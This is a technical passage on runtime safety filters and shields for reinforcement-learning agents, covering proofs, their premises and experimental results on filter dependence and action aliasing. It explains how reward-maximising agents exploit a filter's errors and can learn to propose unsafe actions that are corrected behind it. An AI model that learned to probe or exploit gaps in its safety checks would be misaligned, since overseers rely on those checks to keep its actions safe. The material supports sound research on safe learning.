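A backup policy can be used to construct the function B. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and sets B to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. For the car, the smallest distance to the wall during full braking is d − v²/10, the formula above. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter then chooses the one closest to the proposed action, so it uses the backup policy to calculate B but doesn't have to execute that policy.

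Filters based on reachability often intervene only when the system reaches the boundary of the safe set. With such a filter, the car could accelerate freely until B reached zero, and the filter would then brake as hard as possible. This gives the policy more freedom but makes the intervention more abrupt.

### The nearest safe action

Replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one is called projection. Predictive filters and barrier functions both use it, but its simplest form looks only one step ahead. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add such a correction to the policy as a final layer. They measure a quantity that has to stay below a limit C, such as a temperature, and predict its next value as

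c + g · a

Here c is the current value, a is the action, and g describes how strongly the action affects the quantity. A neural network trained on past data supplies g for each state.

If the prediction for the proposed action exceeds the limit, the layer subtracts just enough to meet it:

safe action = a − λg, with λ = (c + g · a − C) / (g · g)

If the prediction is within the limit, λ is 0 and the action does not change. The formula is exact for this linear prediction if only one constraint needs correcting at a time.

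Suppose a data centre is at 24°C and has a limit of 25°C. The policy proposes reducing the cooling by 4 units, and each unit raises the next temperature by 0.5°C. The predicted temperature is 26°C, which is 1°C over the limit, so λ is 1/0.5² = 4. The layer reduces the cut to 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, which brings the predicted temperature down to 25°C.

This kind of correction suits systems in which an action has its main effect almost at once, but not the car if the only measured quantity is the distance to the wall. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, accelerating for one step leaves the car 39.75 metres away, so the prediction shows no violation. The car could keep accelerating until the next step would take it into the wall, long after it was too late to stop.

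Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by setting the limit slightly inside the true boundary, and a small margin was enough in their simulations. The car would need a margin of 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the margin were fixed, it would still be 40 metres at 1 m/s, when the car could stop within 10 centimetres.

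## Why filtering should stop both kinds, and what that assumes

A runtime filter checks where an action could lead, not why the policy proposed it. It should therefore stop exploratory and exploitative unsafe actions alike. For the requirement never to fail, the argument is a short proof by induction:

1. The system starts in the safe set.
2. If the system is in the safe set at one step, at least one action is certain to keep it there, and the filter lets only such actions through. The system is therefore still in the safe set at the next step.
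3. By repetition, the system is in the safe set at every step. The safe set contains no failure states, so the system never fails.

The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the filter blocks an unsafe proposal whether it comes from a random draw, a penalty that is too low or a wrong value estimate. It stops the walker from making a random move over the cliff edge, and the two-route drone from taking the short route when that route has the highest estimated value. Changing the reward, the exploration rate or the stage of training changes which actions the policy proposes, but not which actions the filter allows.

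Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for their shields. They also show that the agent can violate the specification only after the environment has done something the model excludes.

The proof does not fully apply to a filter that allows a small risk at each action, because these risks add up and can lead to a state where every action's risk exceeds the limit.

Even for the strict requirement, the proof depends on five premises:

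- The specification names every harm that matters.
- The model includes everything the environment can do.
- The filter knows which state the system is in.
- A permitted action always exists.
- Every action passes through the filter, and the verdict comes in time.

### Harms missing from the specification

The specification for the hot-water tank covers only the water level and the valve. Suppose the heater overheats when the level is below 20 litres. The filter would let the agent keep the tank at 5 litres, because no rule forbids it. An agent that explores at random would reach low levels now and then, but one that had learned that a low level saves energy would stay there and ruin the heater.

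Engineers can review a short list of rules more easily than a trained network, and they can add a rule without changing the reward. But they may not think of a necessary rule until the heater has failed.

Shperberg and colleagues designed their shield for harms that nobody foresaw. It records catastrophic actions and blocks them from then on. They tested it on a grid where an agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but more than 10²⁵ arrangements of it were possible, and the agent could not apply what it learned from one arrangement to another. The agent with the shield never repeated a mistake, whereas every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. It was also the only agent that reliably learned the best route, while most of the others ended up hardly moving.

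The method works only if someone can tell which action caused the accident. In these experiments, the environment gave the agent this information. Without it, a filter that blocked the last action before each accident would be useless for the car approaching the cliff. It would block braking at the edge, the best action left, and still permit holding speed at 41 metres. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the cause by running a simulator backwards or by having experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

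A list also helps only if the same state comes up again. In a system with continuous positions and speeds, this practically never happens. A neural network trained on the list could recognise similar states, but it might let through a mistake that is on the list.

### Events missing from the model

In the tank model, inflow is at most 2 litres per second. Suppose the agent opens the valve at a level of 93, which the filter permits, and a fault lets in 3 litres during the first second. The level rises to 96, and two more seconds of ordinary inflow can bring it to 100, so one extra litre is enough to break the guarantee.

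Alshiekh and colleagues only require their shield to work in environments that fit the model, so when they compute it, they count every departure from the model as a win for the agent. After a departure, the shield permits every action and so offers no protection. Engineers who expect faults therefore need a separate alarm and an emergency procedure.

The model doesn't have to be exact, however. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues) proves that a shield against a set of forbidden states needs no probabilities. The shield works if the model includes every transition that can happen, and any extra transitions only make it more cautious. If the specification also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model's possible transitions have to match the real ones exactly, because an invented transition could make a dead end look as if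 it had a way out.

A model can be learned from the agent's own experience when nobody can supply one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that is built during training without prior knowledge of the system. The algorithm treats situations that have led to similar results as the same state, so the shield can block an action the agent has never tried if it resembles one that went wrong. The shield permits actions it has no evidence about, because otherwise the agent could not explore. It made undesired events much rarer during training, but it cannot rule them out.

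*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method counts transitions during training and calculates a range for each probability, which gives a range for the risk of each action. Suppose that range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it. Before there are any data, the robust shield classifies every action as too risky, and the optimistic shield classifies almost every action as safe.

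### Uncertainty about the current state

A filter that mistakes one state for another can permit an action that is unsafe in the real state. To prevent this, Carr and colleagues track every state the system could be in, given its past actions and observations. After each action, their filter, called a shield, works out which states could come next and removes those that don't fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whichever of the possible states it is in.

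Suppose a drone in fog could be in cell 3A or 4A. If moving north is safe from 3A but might cause a crash from 4A, the shield blocks the move, even if 4A is very unlikely. Because the requirement is never to fail, the shield doesn't need the probabilities.

Carr and colleagues tested this on six tasks that required agents to navigate with limited information. Agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations over 5,000 training episodes (at most one per episode) and another 1,023 after training. Agents with a shield had none in either phase. Giving an agent without a shield the list of possible states was not enough to make it safe, because the list describes where the system may be but not what an action would lead to.

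The shield can also make it worthwhile to gather information. In one task, an agent has to reach a goal without colliding with a moving robot that it cannot always see. At one point the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been there, and the agent scanned its surroundings, which ruled out some possible states. But an agent can stay safe without reaching the goal. One that chose at random among the permitted actions in this task reached it only 8% of the time.

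The list has to include the true state, which requires a correct model of both the sensors and the movements. It can also become so long that the shield permits very few actions. For example, the robot arm with only a colour camera often could not tell hot wax from cool wax, so a filter that considered both possibilities would have had to lift the pan early every time.

### States with no safe action

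If engineers compute the safe set exactly, every state in it has a permitted action. This guarantee does not cover a system that starts outside the set or that an unexpected push moves out of it.

Uncertainty can also leave an agent with no action that is sure to be safe. If a drone could be just west or just east of a building and can move only east or west, each move is dangerous in one of the two cases. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield with only a list of forbidden states may block every action. Their own shields also require that the agent can still reach its goal, which keeps it away from such dead ends.

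When no action meets the risk limit, some filters permit the least risky ones. The shield by Brorholt and colleagues normally permits actions with a risk of at most 5%. If there are none, it permits every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. This lets the agent keep acting, but at a risk above the 5% limit.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a single rule for both cases. They train a network that corrects the proposed action so as to minimise

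‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ × max(0, Q + δ)

where Q is the predicted harm, negative if the action is safe, and δ is a safety margin. If the proposed action has a Q of −δ or lower, both terms are zero and the action stays as it is. If no action is that safe and λ is large, the harm term dominates, and the best choice is close to the action with the least predicted harm. The gap in predicted harm is at most the squared width of the action range divided by λ. For a single action between −1 and 1 and a λ of 400, it is at most 4/400 = 0.01.

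The researchers tried this on a humanoid robot standing near boxes that represented a person. After a light push, the robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from them. The researchers had not trained a separate recovery controller or added a reward for falling that way.

### Bypasses and late verdicts

The proof covers only actions that pass through the filter. During training, Brorholt and colleagues apply the shield to exploitation but not to exploration. Their agents explore by taking random actions in 5% of steps, and these can include actions that the shield would block. The researchers allow this because a cautious shield can keep the agent from ever collecting the data that would show a blocked action to be safe. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agents missed better routes in two of the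 five tasks.

A shield can block an unsafe action only if it reaches its verdict before the agent acts. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured how long a shield takes to compute its verdicts while the agent is running. They used a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake has to avoid the other and its own body. A snake can change direction only at crossings, so the shield computes the risks at the next crossing while the snake moves along a corridor.

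Over 200 computations, looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average but about 3 seconds in the worst case. At close to 30 steps, the average was more than 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the length of the snakes made little difference.

With a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake lost no training games to collisions. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar problem with a lookahead of ten steps.

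Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee a maximum computation time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the result. A drone that can hover may be able to wait, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels 60 metres in 3 seconds, which is more than the 40 metres the car in the earlier example needed to stop. A filter for such a car would have to brake by default until the result arrived.

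### Fast filters with learned critics

A neural network can check an action almost instantly. Zhang and colleagues train one network, called a safety critic, to predict the greatest harm the system will ever suffer if it takes a given action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network learns from these predictions how to correct unsafe proposed actions. Their filter needs no model of the robot and no search while the robot is moving. In a task where the humanoid walks while avoiding a protected region, it was safe 99.95% of the time and earned 97% as much return as it would have without a filter.

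The researchers describe the critic's verdict as a practical estimate and not as a formal certificate. The network only approximates the values it is meant to learn. The training method also discounts later harm, so even a perfectly trained critic can be wrong. It learns values that satisfy

Q = (1 − γ) × h + γ × max(h, next Q)

where h is the harm in the current state and γ is a discount factor. Suppose h is −1 in every state before a crash and 1 in a crash. If a crash is certain to happen in n steps, the value is

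Q = 2γⁿ − 1

The drone can pick up an extra parcel but will then run out of battery. With γ at 0.99 and a crash 60 steps away, Q is 0.09, so the filter blocks the detour. If the battery lasts 120 steps, Q is −0.40, and a filter without a margin permits the detour although the crash is just as certain. A margin of 0.5 would block this detour, but it would miss a crash more than 137 steps away. The discount factor made a distant penalty too weak in the reward, and it can cause the same error in the filter.

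### Why a reward maximiser finds more of the filter's errors

A perfect filter stops unsafe proposals whether they come from exploration or exploitation, but if the filter makes mistakes, the source can matter a great deal.

Suppose an agent has 500 actions in each state. Fifty are unsafe, and each of these pays more than any safe action. The filter correctly permits all the safe actions, but it also permits each unsafe one with probability 1%, independently of the others. An agent that proposes actions at random executes an unsafe one with probability

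50/500 × 0.01 = 0.001

or 0.1% of the time. An agent that takes the best-paid action on the filter's list executes an unsafe one whenever the list contains at least one. The probability of this is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The same filter therefore lets the reward maximiser act unsafely about 400 times as often as the random explorer. Over ten decisions, the random explorer has a 1% chance of at least one unsafe action, and the maximiser has a 99% chance. For the maximiser to act unsafely in only 0.1% of states, the filter's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.002%.

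The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If unsafe actions yielded less reward than safe ones, a maximiser with correct estimates would never choose them. If the filter's errors were clustered, so that it passed all 50 unsafe actions in 1% of states and none elsewhere, the maximiser would act unsafely in only 1% of states, which is still ten times the random explorer's rate.

The rate also depends on how the policy and the filter interact. If a policy has finished training and proposes only its top-ranked action, which the filter replaces with a safe one when necessary, it has one attempt per state, and the rate is again 1%. But if the policy keeps training with the filter in place, it can learn which unsafe actions get through and propose those.

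This is the same selection effect that makes an agent favour actions it overestimates, except that here the error is in the filter. The selection can also happen inside the filter. Zhang and colleagues train a backup policy to find the action with the lowest predicted harm, so it is especially likely to choose actions whose harm the critic underestimates. The critic then learns from those choices. In their humanoid experiments, they kept the backup policy close to actions the robot had already executed to reduce this kind of error.

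### Trained agents and faulty filters

Brorholt and colleagues ran experiments in which the filter could not detect a risk and taking that risk could bring high rewards. In a task called crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows one of them for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives higher rewards but can lead into an unsafe state. In a second task, gravity, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous.

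The researchers varied how many steps the shield looked ahead and repeated each run 100 times. The table gives the average reward of the final policies and the share of their episodes that were unsafe.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
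| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, agents took the higher-reward road whenever the shield's lookahead was 75 steps or fewer. The figures are identical, so they probably did so every time. An agent that picked a road at random would have had about half as many unsafe episodes. In gravity, every increase in lookahead made the final policies safer and reduced their reward.

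A third task shows how reward can distort what the filter learns. An aircraft has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. Agents often visit high-reward states, so the shield has more data about them and estimates their risk within a narrower range. A robust shield judges each action by the upper end of its range, so these familiar states look safer than unfamiliar ones that may be better. The shield then keeps the agent on its familiar route. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. Much of the time, the shield found no action within the limit and used its fallback rule.

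The experiments support the assumption behind the calculation above, that agents trained for reward end up using the unsafe options a filter leaves open if those options increase reward. They do not measure the 400-fold gap, because they do not compare a random explorer with a reward maximiser behind the same faulty filter. In crossroads and gravity, the filter's fault was a short lookahead rather than scattered random errors.

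### Margins, retraining and worst-case models

A safety margin makes errors of this kind rarer. Suppose the filter's 1% error rate comes from normally distributed errors in its harm estimates, with every unsafe action 2.33 standard deviations above the limit. A margin of one standard deviation reduces the share of states in which the maximiser acts unsafely from 39% to about 2%, and a margin of two reduces it to 0.04%. But if the safe actions are equally far below the limit, the filter wrongly blocks 9% of them with the smaller margin and 37% with the larger one. A margin does little against large errors, such as those the filter can make when it faces a danger it has never encountered.

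*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes a margin that depends on how much the filter's model has learned. The filter treats strong disagreement within an ensemble of prediction networks as a failure, so it keeps the agent in regions where the networks agree. As the agent collects more data, these regions grow and the filter becomes less restrictive. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking, this method had at most a hundredth as many failures during training as established safe learning methods. The safety carries over to the real environment only if the model is accurate throughout the regions where the networks agree.

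The same method retrains the filter in every round. It updates the model with new data, trains a filter against the previous round's policy, tests that filter, and, if it passes, trains a new policy behind it. Retraining corrects errors that the previous policy exposed, but the new policy may expose different ones, which can't be corrected until the next round.

In the example with 500 actions, a state with at least one wrongly permitted unsafe action has about 1.3 on average. One or two corrections would usually be enough for such a state if they did not create new errors elsewhere. But each correction needs an example of the mistake. A simulator or a learned model can supply examples without harm, but only of dangers that it reproduces.

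The filter's training data also matters. Zhang and colleagues keep old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations, because the critic might otherwise forget them once the policy has learned to avoid them. They train the filter on both random and recorded proposals, and they sometimes let the backup policy control the robot so that the critic can learn from the results of that policy's actions.

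More frequent retraining does not always help. When Brorholt and colleagues updated their shield every 250 episodes, the final aircraft policies were unsafe in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% when they updated it every 2,000. In the gravity task, the shorter interval gave 0.0% and the longer one 8.2%.

A worst-case model that covers every possible outcome leaves no errors for a maximiser to find. The filter's error rate is then zero, and so is 1 − 1⁵⁰. Statistics can support such a model, but only with a lot of data. One version of the shield by Brorholt and colleagues uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency can be from the true probability. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 observations of an action still leave a margin of about six percentage points, so even if the action never failed in those attempts, the bound could not establish that its risk is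 below 5%. In the experiments, this robust shield sometimes did not become precise enough to be useful.

A worst-case model also has to exclude some possibilities, or the agent may be unable to act at all. To allow for the faulty valve on the water tank, engineers can raise the highest inflow in the model from 2 to 3 litres per second. The filter then permits opening the valve up to a level of 90 instead of 93, which restricts the agent only slightly more. If they allow for a burst pipe that lets in 40 litres per second whenever the valve is open, three seconds could bring in 120 litres, more than the tank can hold. Opening the valve would never be safe, and leaving it closed could eventually empty the tank. The safe set would then contain no states, so the agent could not start in a safe state, as the proof requires.

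## What a policy learns when it is trained behind a filter

A filter can block an action that the policy still rates best. Behind a filter with a 3% risk limit, the two-route delivery drone never flies the short route, yet its policy may still propose that route on every delivery. If it does, the drone would crash in one run out of twenty with the filter switched off. Whether the policy keeps proposing the short route depends partly on which action training credits with the result when the filter replaces the proposed one.

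### Three ways to credit a replaced action

Suppose the policy proposes the short route and the filter replaces it with the safe one, which returns 86. Training can credit the 86 to the short route, the action that the policy proposed. Proposing the safe route also returns 86, so the policy may settle on either. This approach treats the filter as part of the environment, like a wind that always blows the drone onto the safe route.

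Training can instead credit the 86 to the action the drone carried out. The drone then collects no data about the short route, so its estimate for that route never changes. If the estimate started at 0, the drone prefers the safe route. If it started at 100, the drone proposes the short route every time and the filter replaces it.

A filter that removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses has a similar effect, because the agent never experiences the result of a blocked action. Könighofer and colleagues warn that such an action may look like a safe alternative and end up in the final policy.

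The third option is to credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty when the filter corrects it. With a penalty of 1, proposing the short route returns 85 and proposing the safe one returns 86. Any penalty above zero makes the safe proposal better, because the drone gains nothing by proposing the short route behind the filter. Without a filter, the drone gains time on the short route, so the penalty for a crash had to exceed 60 to change its choice.

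But the drone has learned to avoid corrections rather than crashes. If it keeps learning after engineers remove both the filter and the correction penalty, it can discover that the short route gives a return of 86.5 and switch back to it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that the learning method limits which action can be stored. On-policy methods such as PPO learn only from the current policy's own choices, so they have to store the proposed action. Off-policy methods can learn from other controllers' choices, so they can store either the proposed or the corrected action and treat the filter as an expert. The researchers got their best results by penalizing the squared size of the correction, which also measures how far the proposed action was from being safe. In theory, an optimal policy under such a penalty never needs correcting, but they warn that this isn't guaranteed for a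 trained policy.

### Why unsafe proposals can be optimal

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes a in state s. If training credits the proposal and adds no penalty, then

Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a))

Proposing an unsafe action therefore has the same value as proposing the action the filter replaces it with. If the replacement is the best safe action, the unsafe proposal is also optimal. More training would not remove the unsafe proposal, because the policy's estimates are already correct.

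A policy that keeps its choices random can do better by aiming at unsafe actions. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, the filter reduces any acceleration above 0 to 0. Suppose the car earns one point for each m/s² of acceleration it carries out and loses one for each m/s² of braking. Its policy adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², to the acceleration it aims for. If it aims for 0, half of its proposals are to brake, and the average acceleration carried out is −0.4 m/s². If it aims for 2 m/s², the filter reduces nearly all proposals to 0, and the average is −0.01 m/s². The policy therefore earns more by aiming for 2 m/s², which would drive the car into the wall if the filter were removed.

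Subtracting the square of each correction from the reward moves the best aim to about −0.2 m/s². The policy then aims for a safe action, but noise still pushes about 41% of its proposals over the limit.

Some replacements reduce the policy's reward, so training discourages the proposals that trigger them. If the filter responded to every unsafe proposal with full braking, the car would receive less reward for proposing to accelerate than for proposing to coast. Without a penalty for unsafe proposals, training behind a filter therefore discourages only those whose replacements are worse than the best safe action. The policy may keep making the others, so the filter has to stay on after training unless tests show that the policy is safe without it.

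### Snakes trained with and without a shield

Könighofer and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to be safe behind a shield. In their two-player Snake game, an agent gained 10 points for eating an apple and 100 for winning, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. It could win by cutting off the other snake, which was risky.

The researchers trained four versions of the agent for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and another had a plain shield that blocked moves with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had informed shields, one with a risk limit of 1% and one with a limit of 50%. These shields also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked move, even if it had not tried to make that move. Each policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to 1%.

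| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Average reward without a shield | Average reward with a shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Plain shield, 1% | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

During training, all three shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one, but they did worse than it once the shields were removed. The agent trained with a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the unshielded agent, and adding penalties for blocked moves closed less than half of that gap. With a shield in place, the four agents differed by at most 19 wins, which is small enough to be due to chance.

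Wins do not measure safety directly, because a snake can lose either by colliding or because its opponent finishes its apples first. With the shield on, every defeat happened the second way. So the researchers also counted collisions, pausing training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield avoided collisions better than the other three.

A second, more cautious agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, showed the same pattern. The informed shield with the 1% limit clearly reduced this agent's collisions compared with the plain shield, but the one with the 50% limit did not. A lenient shield blocks fewer moves, so it gives the agent fewer penalties to learn from.

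The researchers suggest that penalties for blocked moves are hard to learn from because they apply to moves that might cause a collision several steps later. The unshielded agent received its penalty when it collided, so it had to collide to learn, which is harmless in a video game but expensive with a real drone.

The results cover one game, with one policy reported for each setting, so they do not show how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

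### Dependence on the filter in 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did repeat their training runs in a larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, which uses "run time assurance" to mean runtime filtering. They trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, learning method, filter and way of crediting actions. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested every finished policy with the filter on and off, and called an agent dependent on the filter if its return and success rate dropped sharply without it.

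Researchers have concluded that agents trained behind a filter sometimes become dependent on it. On the pendulum task, however, PPO agents trained behind a filter succeeded in every test, with the filter on or off, if training credited the actions they proposed. The task's reward for staying upright already favours safe behaviour, and even agents trained without a filter never needed one.

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained behind a filter without a penalty for corrections docked in 92% of runs with the filter on and 34% with it off. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap, with agents docking in 73% of runs with the filter on and 46% with it off. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter on (89%) and off (92%). Results also varied between agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

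That filter decided when to intervene by simulating a backup controller. A different filter used a formula for the safe set, and success rates in two-dimensional docking barely changed when it was turned off. The table gives the results for PPO. A violation is a step in which the spacecraft exceeds its speed limits, one of which becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches the target.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
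|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132.1 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 154.9 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, credit to the executed action | 0% | 0% | 18.1 |

Training behind this filter without a penalty for corrections did not teach the agents to slow down. Their success rates did not depend on the filter, but with it off, they broke the speed limits in about two thirds of all steps. Adding the penalty reduced this to about one step per run.

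Crediting the executed action failed completely in this task. The filter intervened in practically every step, and without it, runs lasted only 18 steps on average, almost all of them in violation. The pendulum results suggest that the learning method matters. PPO agents trained this way needed 28 corrections per 200-step run, and without the filter they broke the angle limit after 65 steps on average. Agents trained with SAC, an off-policy method, performed equally well with and without the filter. This fits the rule that on-policy methods must store the action the policy proposed.

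Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. If training has to be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter corrects its actions.

### Many proposals, one executed action

Another problem with a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one is that different unsafe actions can earn the same reward. For the car at 50 metres, proposals to accelerate at 0.1, 1 and 2 m/s² all become coasting, so the reward does not indicate that 0.1 is much closer to safe than 2. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

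Action aliasing matters most for actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of its actions. In the simplest case, each update shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Behind the filter, a correct critic gives every acceleration above 0 the same value, so if the actor proposes 2 m/s², no small change to its output raises the estimate.

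Engineers can place the filter in the environment or in the policy. If it is in the environment, the critic rates the proposed action. If it is in the policy, the filter becomes the policy's last layer, and the critic rates only the action carried out. To update the actor, training then multiplies two slopes:

slope for the proposal = slope of the critic × slope of the filter

For the car, the filter's slope is 1 when the proposal is below 0, because the filter passes it unchanged. Above 0, the slope is 0, because changing the proposal does not change the filter's output. The product is then 0, however good the critic is.

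When an action has more than one dimension, the policy loses only part of the information. Suppose a drone's policy proposes flying east at 3 m/s and north at 1 m/s, and the filter limits the eastward speed to 2 m/s. The policy can still learn a better northward speed from the update, but it can't learn that the eastward speed it proposed was too fast.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. For some methods with random policies, including A2C, every update is the same too. The placements differ for policies that always give the same action in the same state. A critic that rates proposals is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can leave some slope where there should be none, while a filter inside the policy always removes that slope.

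The researchers compared the placements on four simulated tasks (balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, managing a building's energy use and navigating around obstacles), with seven training runs each. With TD3, a method that trains such non-random policies, the two placements worked about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, placing the filter in the environment worked clearly better, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

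A penalty proportional to the squared correction gives the policy the missing gradient toward the safe range. If the penalty has weight w and the filter reduces a proposed acceleration a > 0 to 0, the penalty is wa² and its slope is 2wa. The slope falls from 4w at 2 m/s² to zero at 0, so the penalty alone moves the proposal only to the edge of the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues also train a second critic that predicts future penalties, so the policy can learn to avoid situations where corrections are likely. This worked better than the simple penalty on three tasks, but worse on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles.

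With one or the other of these remedies, placing the filter in the policy always did at least as well as placing it in the environment with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Large penalties made some pendulum policies much worse and slightly reduced A2C's returns in the navigation task.

### The cost of a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the return that an agent can eventually reach, although engineers often assume that filters do. A perfect filter here is one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. If a policy comes within ε of the best return achievable behind such a filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

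A policy that never fails proposes only safe actions, and a perfect filter passes all of them, so the policy gets the same return with the filter as without it. The best return behind the filter is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy. It can't be higher, because the system carries out only safe actions.

The comparison is with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. The two-route drone earns 86 behind a filter and could earn 86.5 without one. The safety requirement causes this half-point loss, so any other method of meeting the requirement would lose the half point too.

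The theorem also says that the system never fails during training, and that a learning method which converges in ordinary environments still converges behind the filter. Apart from technical conditions, it assumes the following:

- Every training episode starts in the safe set.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change either.

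Many practical filters do not meet these conditions. Some are retrained along with the policy, and a filter with a poor backup policy blocks many safe actions, as in the hallway example. The theorem also covers only the requirement never to fail. Heck and colleagues showed that there may be no perfect filter for a limit on total risk.

The theorem applies only if the same filter stays on after training. It doesn't guarantee the safety of the policy without the filter, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

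Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In one, a small car drives to a goal while avoiding pillars and a wall. In the other, it circles a point as fast as it can inside a square wall. They used two filters based on neural networks: one relies on a learned estimate of whether the car can stay safe, and the other simulates a learned backup policy, as in model predictive shielding.

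The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The estimate-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with constrained policy optimisation or with SAC when episodes ended at a violation, neither of which used a filter. In the goal task, the filtered agents ended with about the same return as SAC. In the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter had a clearly higher return than every other agent.

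Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments show, on two fairly simple tasks, that the result can roughly hold with approximate filters. In the circling task, the agent with the filter must have reached a higher return because it learned better than the agents without it, since a filter only removes options and can't raise the best possible return.

### Faster and slower learning

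The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes. In the circling task, training was also much faster with the simulating filter than with the other methods. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car driving fast along the circle often hits the wall, while the filter keeps the car on routes that it can learn from. In the goal task, where the car often had a clear path anyway, the filter made less difference to learning speed.

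Engineers can add to this advantage by starting every episode in a safe state. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw random starting states until the filter finds a safe plan from one of them. The agent then spends no time on situations where failure may already be unavoidable.

In other experiments, agents learned more slowly or not at all. Hamilton and colleagues trained SAC agents on two-dimensional docking behind a filter without a penalty, and the agents did not improve. Unfiltered agents did better, although almost no SAC agents docked in any setting. The researchers think the filtered agents failed to improve because SAC deliberately seeks out untried actions and has difficulty learning from the results without a signal that the filter has intervened.

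Filters that switched to a backup controller at the last moment let PPO agents reach high returns with less data than filters that corrected actions gradually. Gradual filters start correcting earlier, which keeps the agent away from the edge of the safe set, so it encounters a narrower range of situations. In three-dimensional docking, one of the gradual filters prevented the agents from improving at all.

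A strict limit can also slow an agent down at its task. In Snake, the agent with a 1% limit earned slightly less during training than the one with a 50% limit, because the shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk, and its opponent finished first.

Some reported gains from safe learning methods may come from unfair comparisons. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to repeat published studies, they found that some had given only the safe method easier starting positions, or had tuned only that method's settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this. Oh and colleagues gave all methods the same number of training steps and networks of the same size, but did not tune a penalty for the unfiltered SAC agent, which learned about safety only from episodes that ended early.

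### Policies that learn to work with the filter

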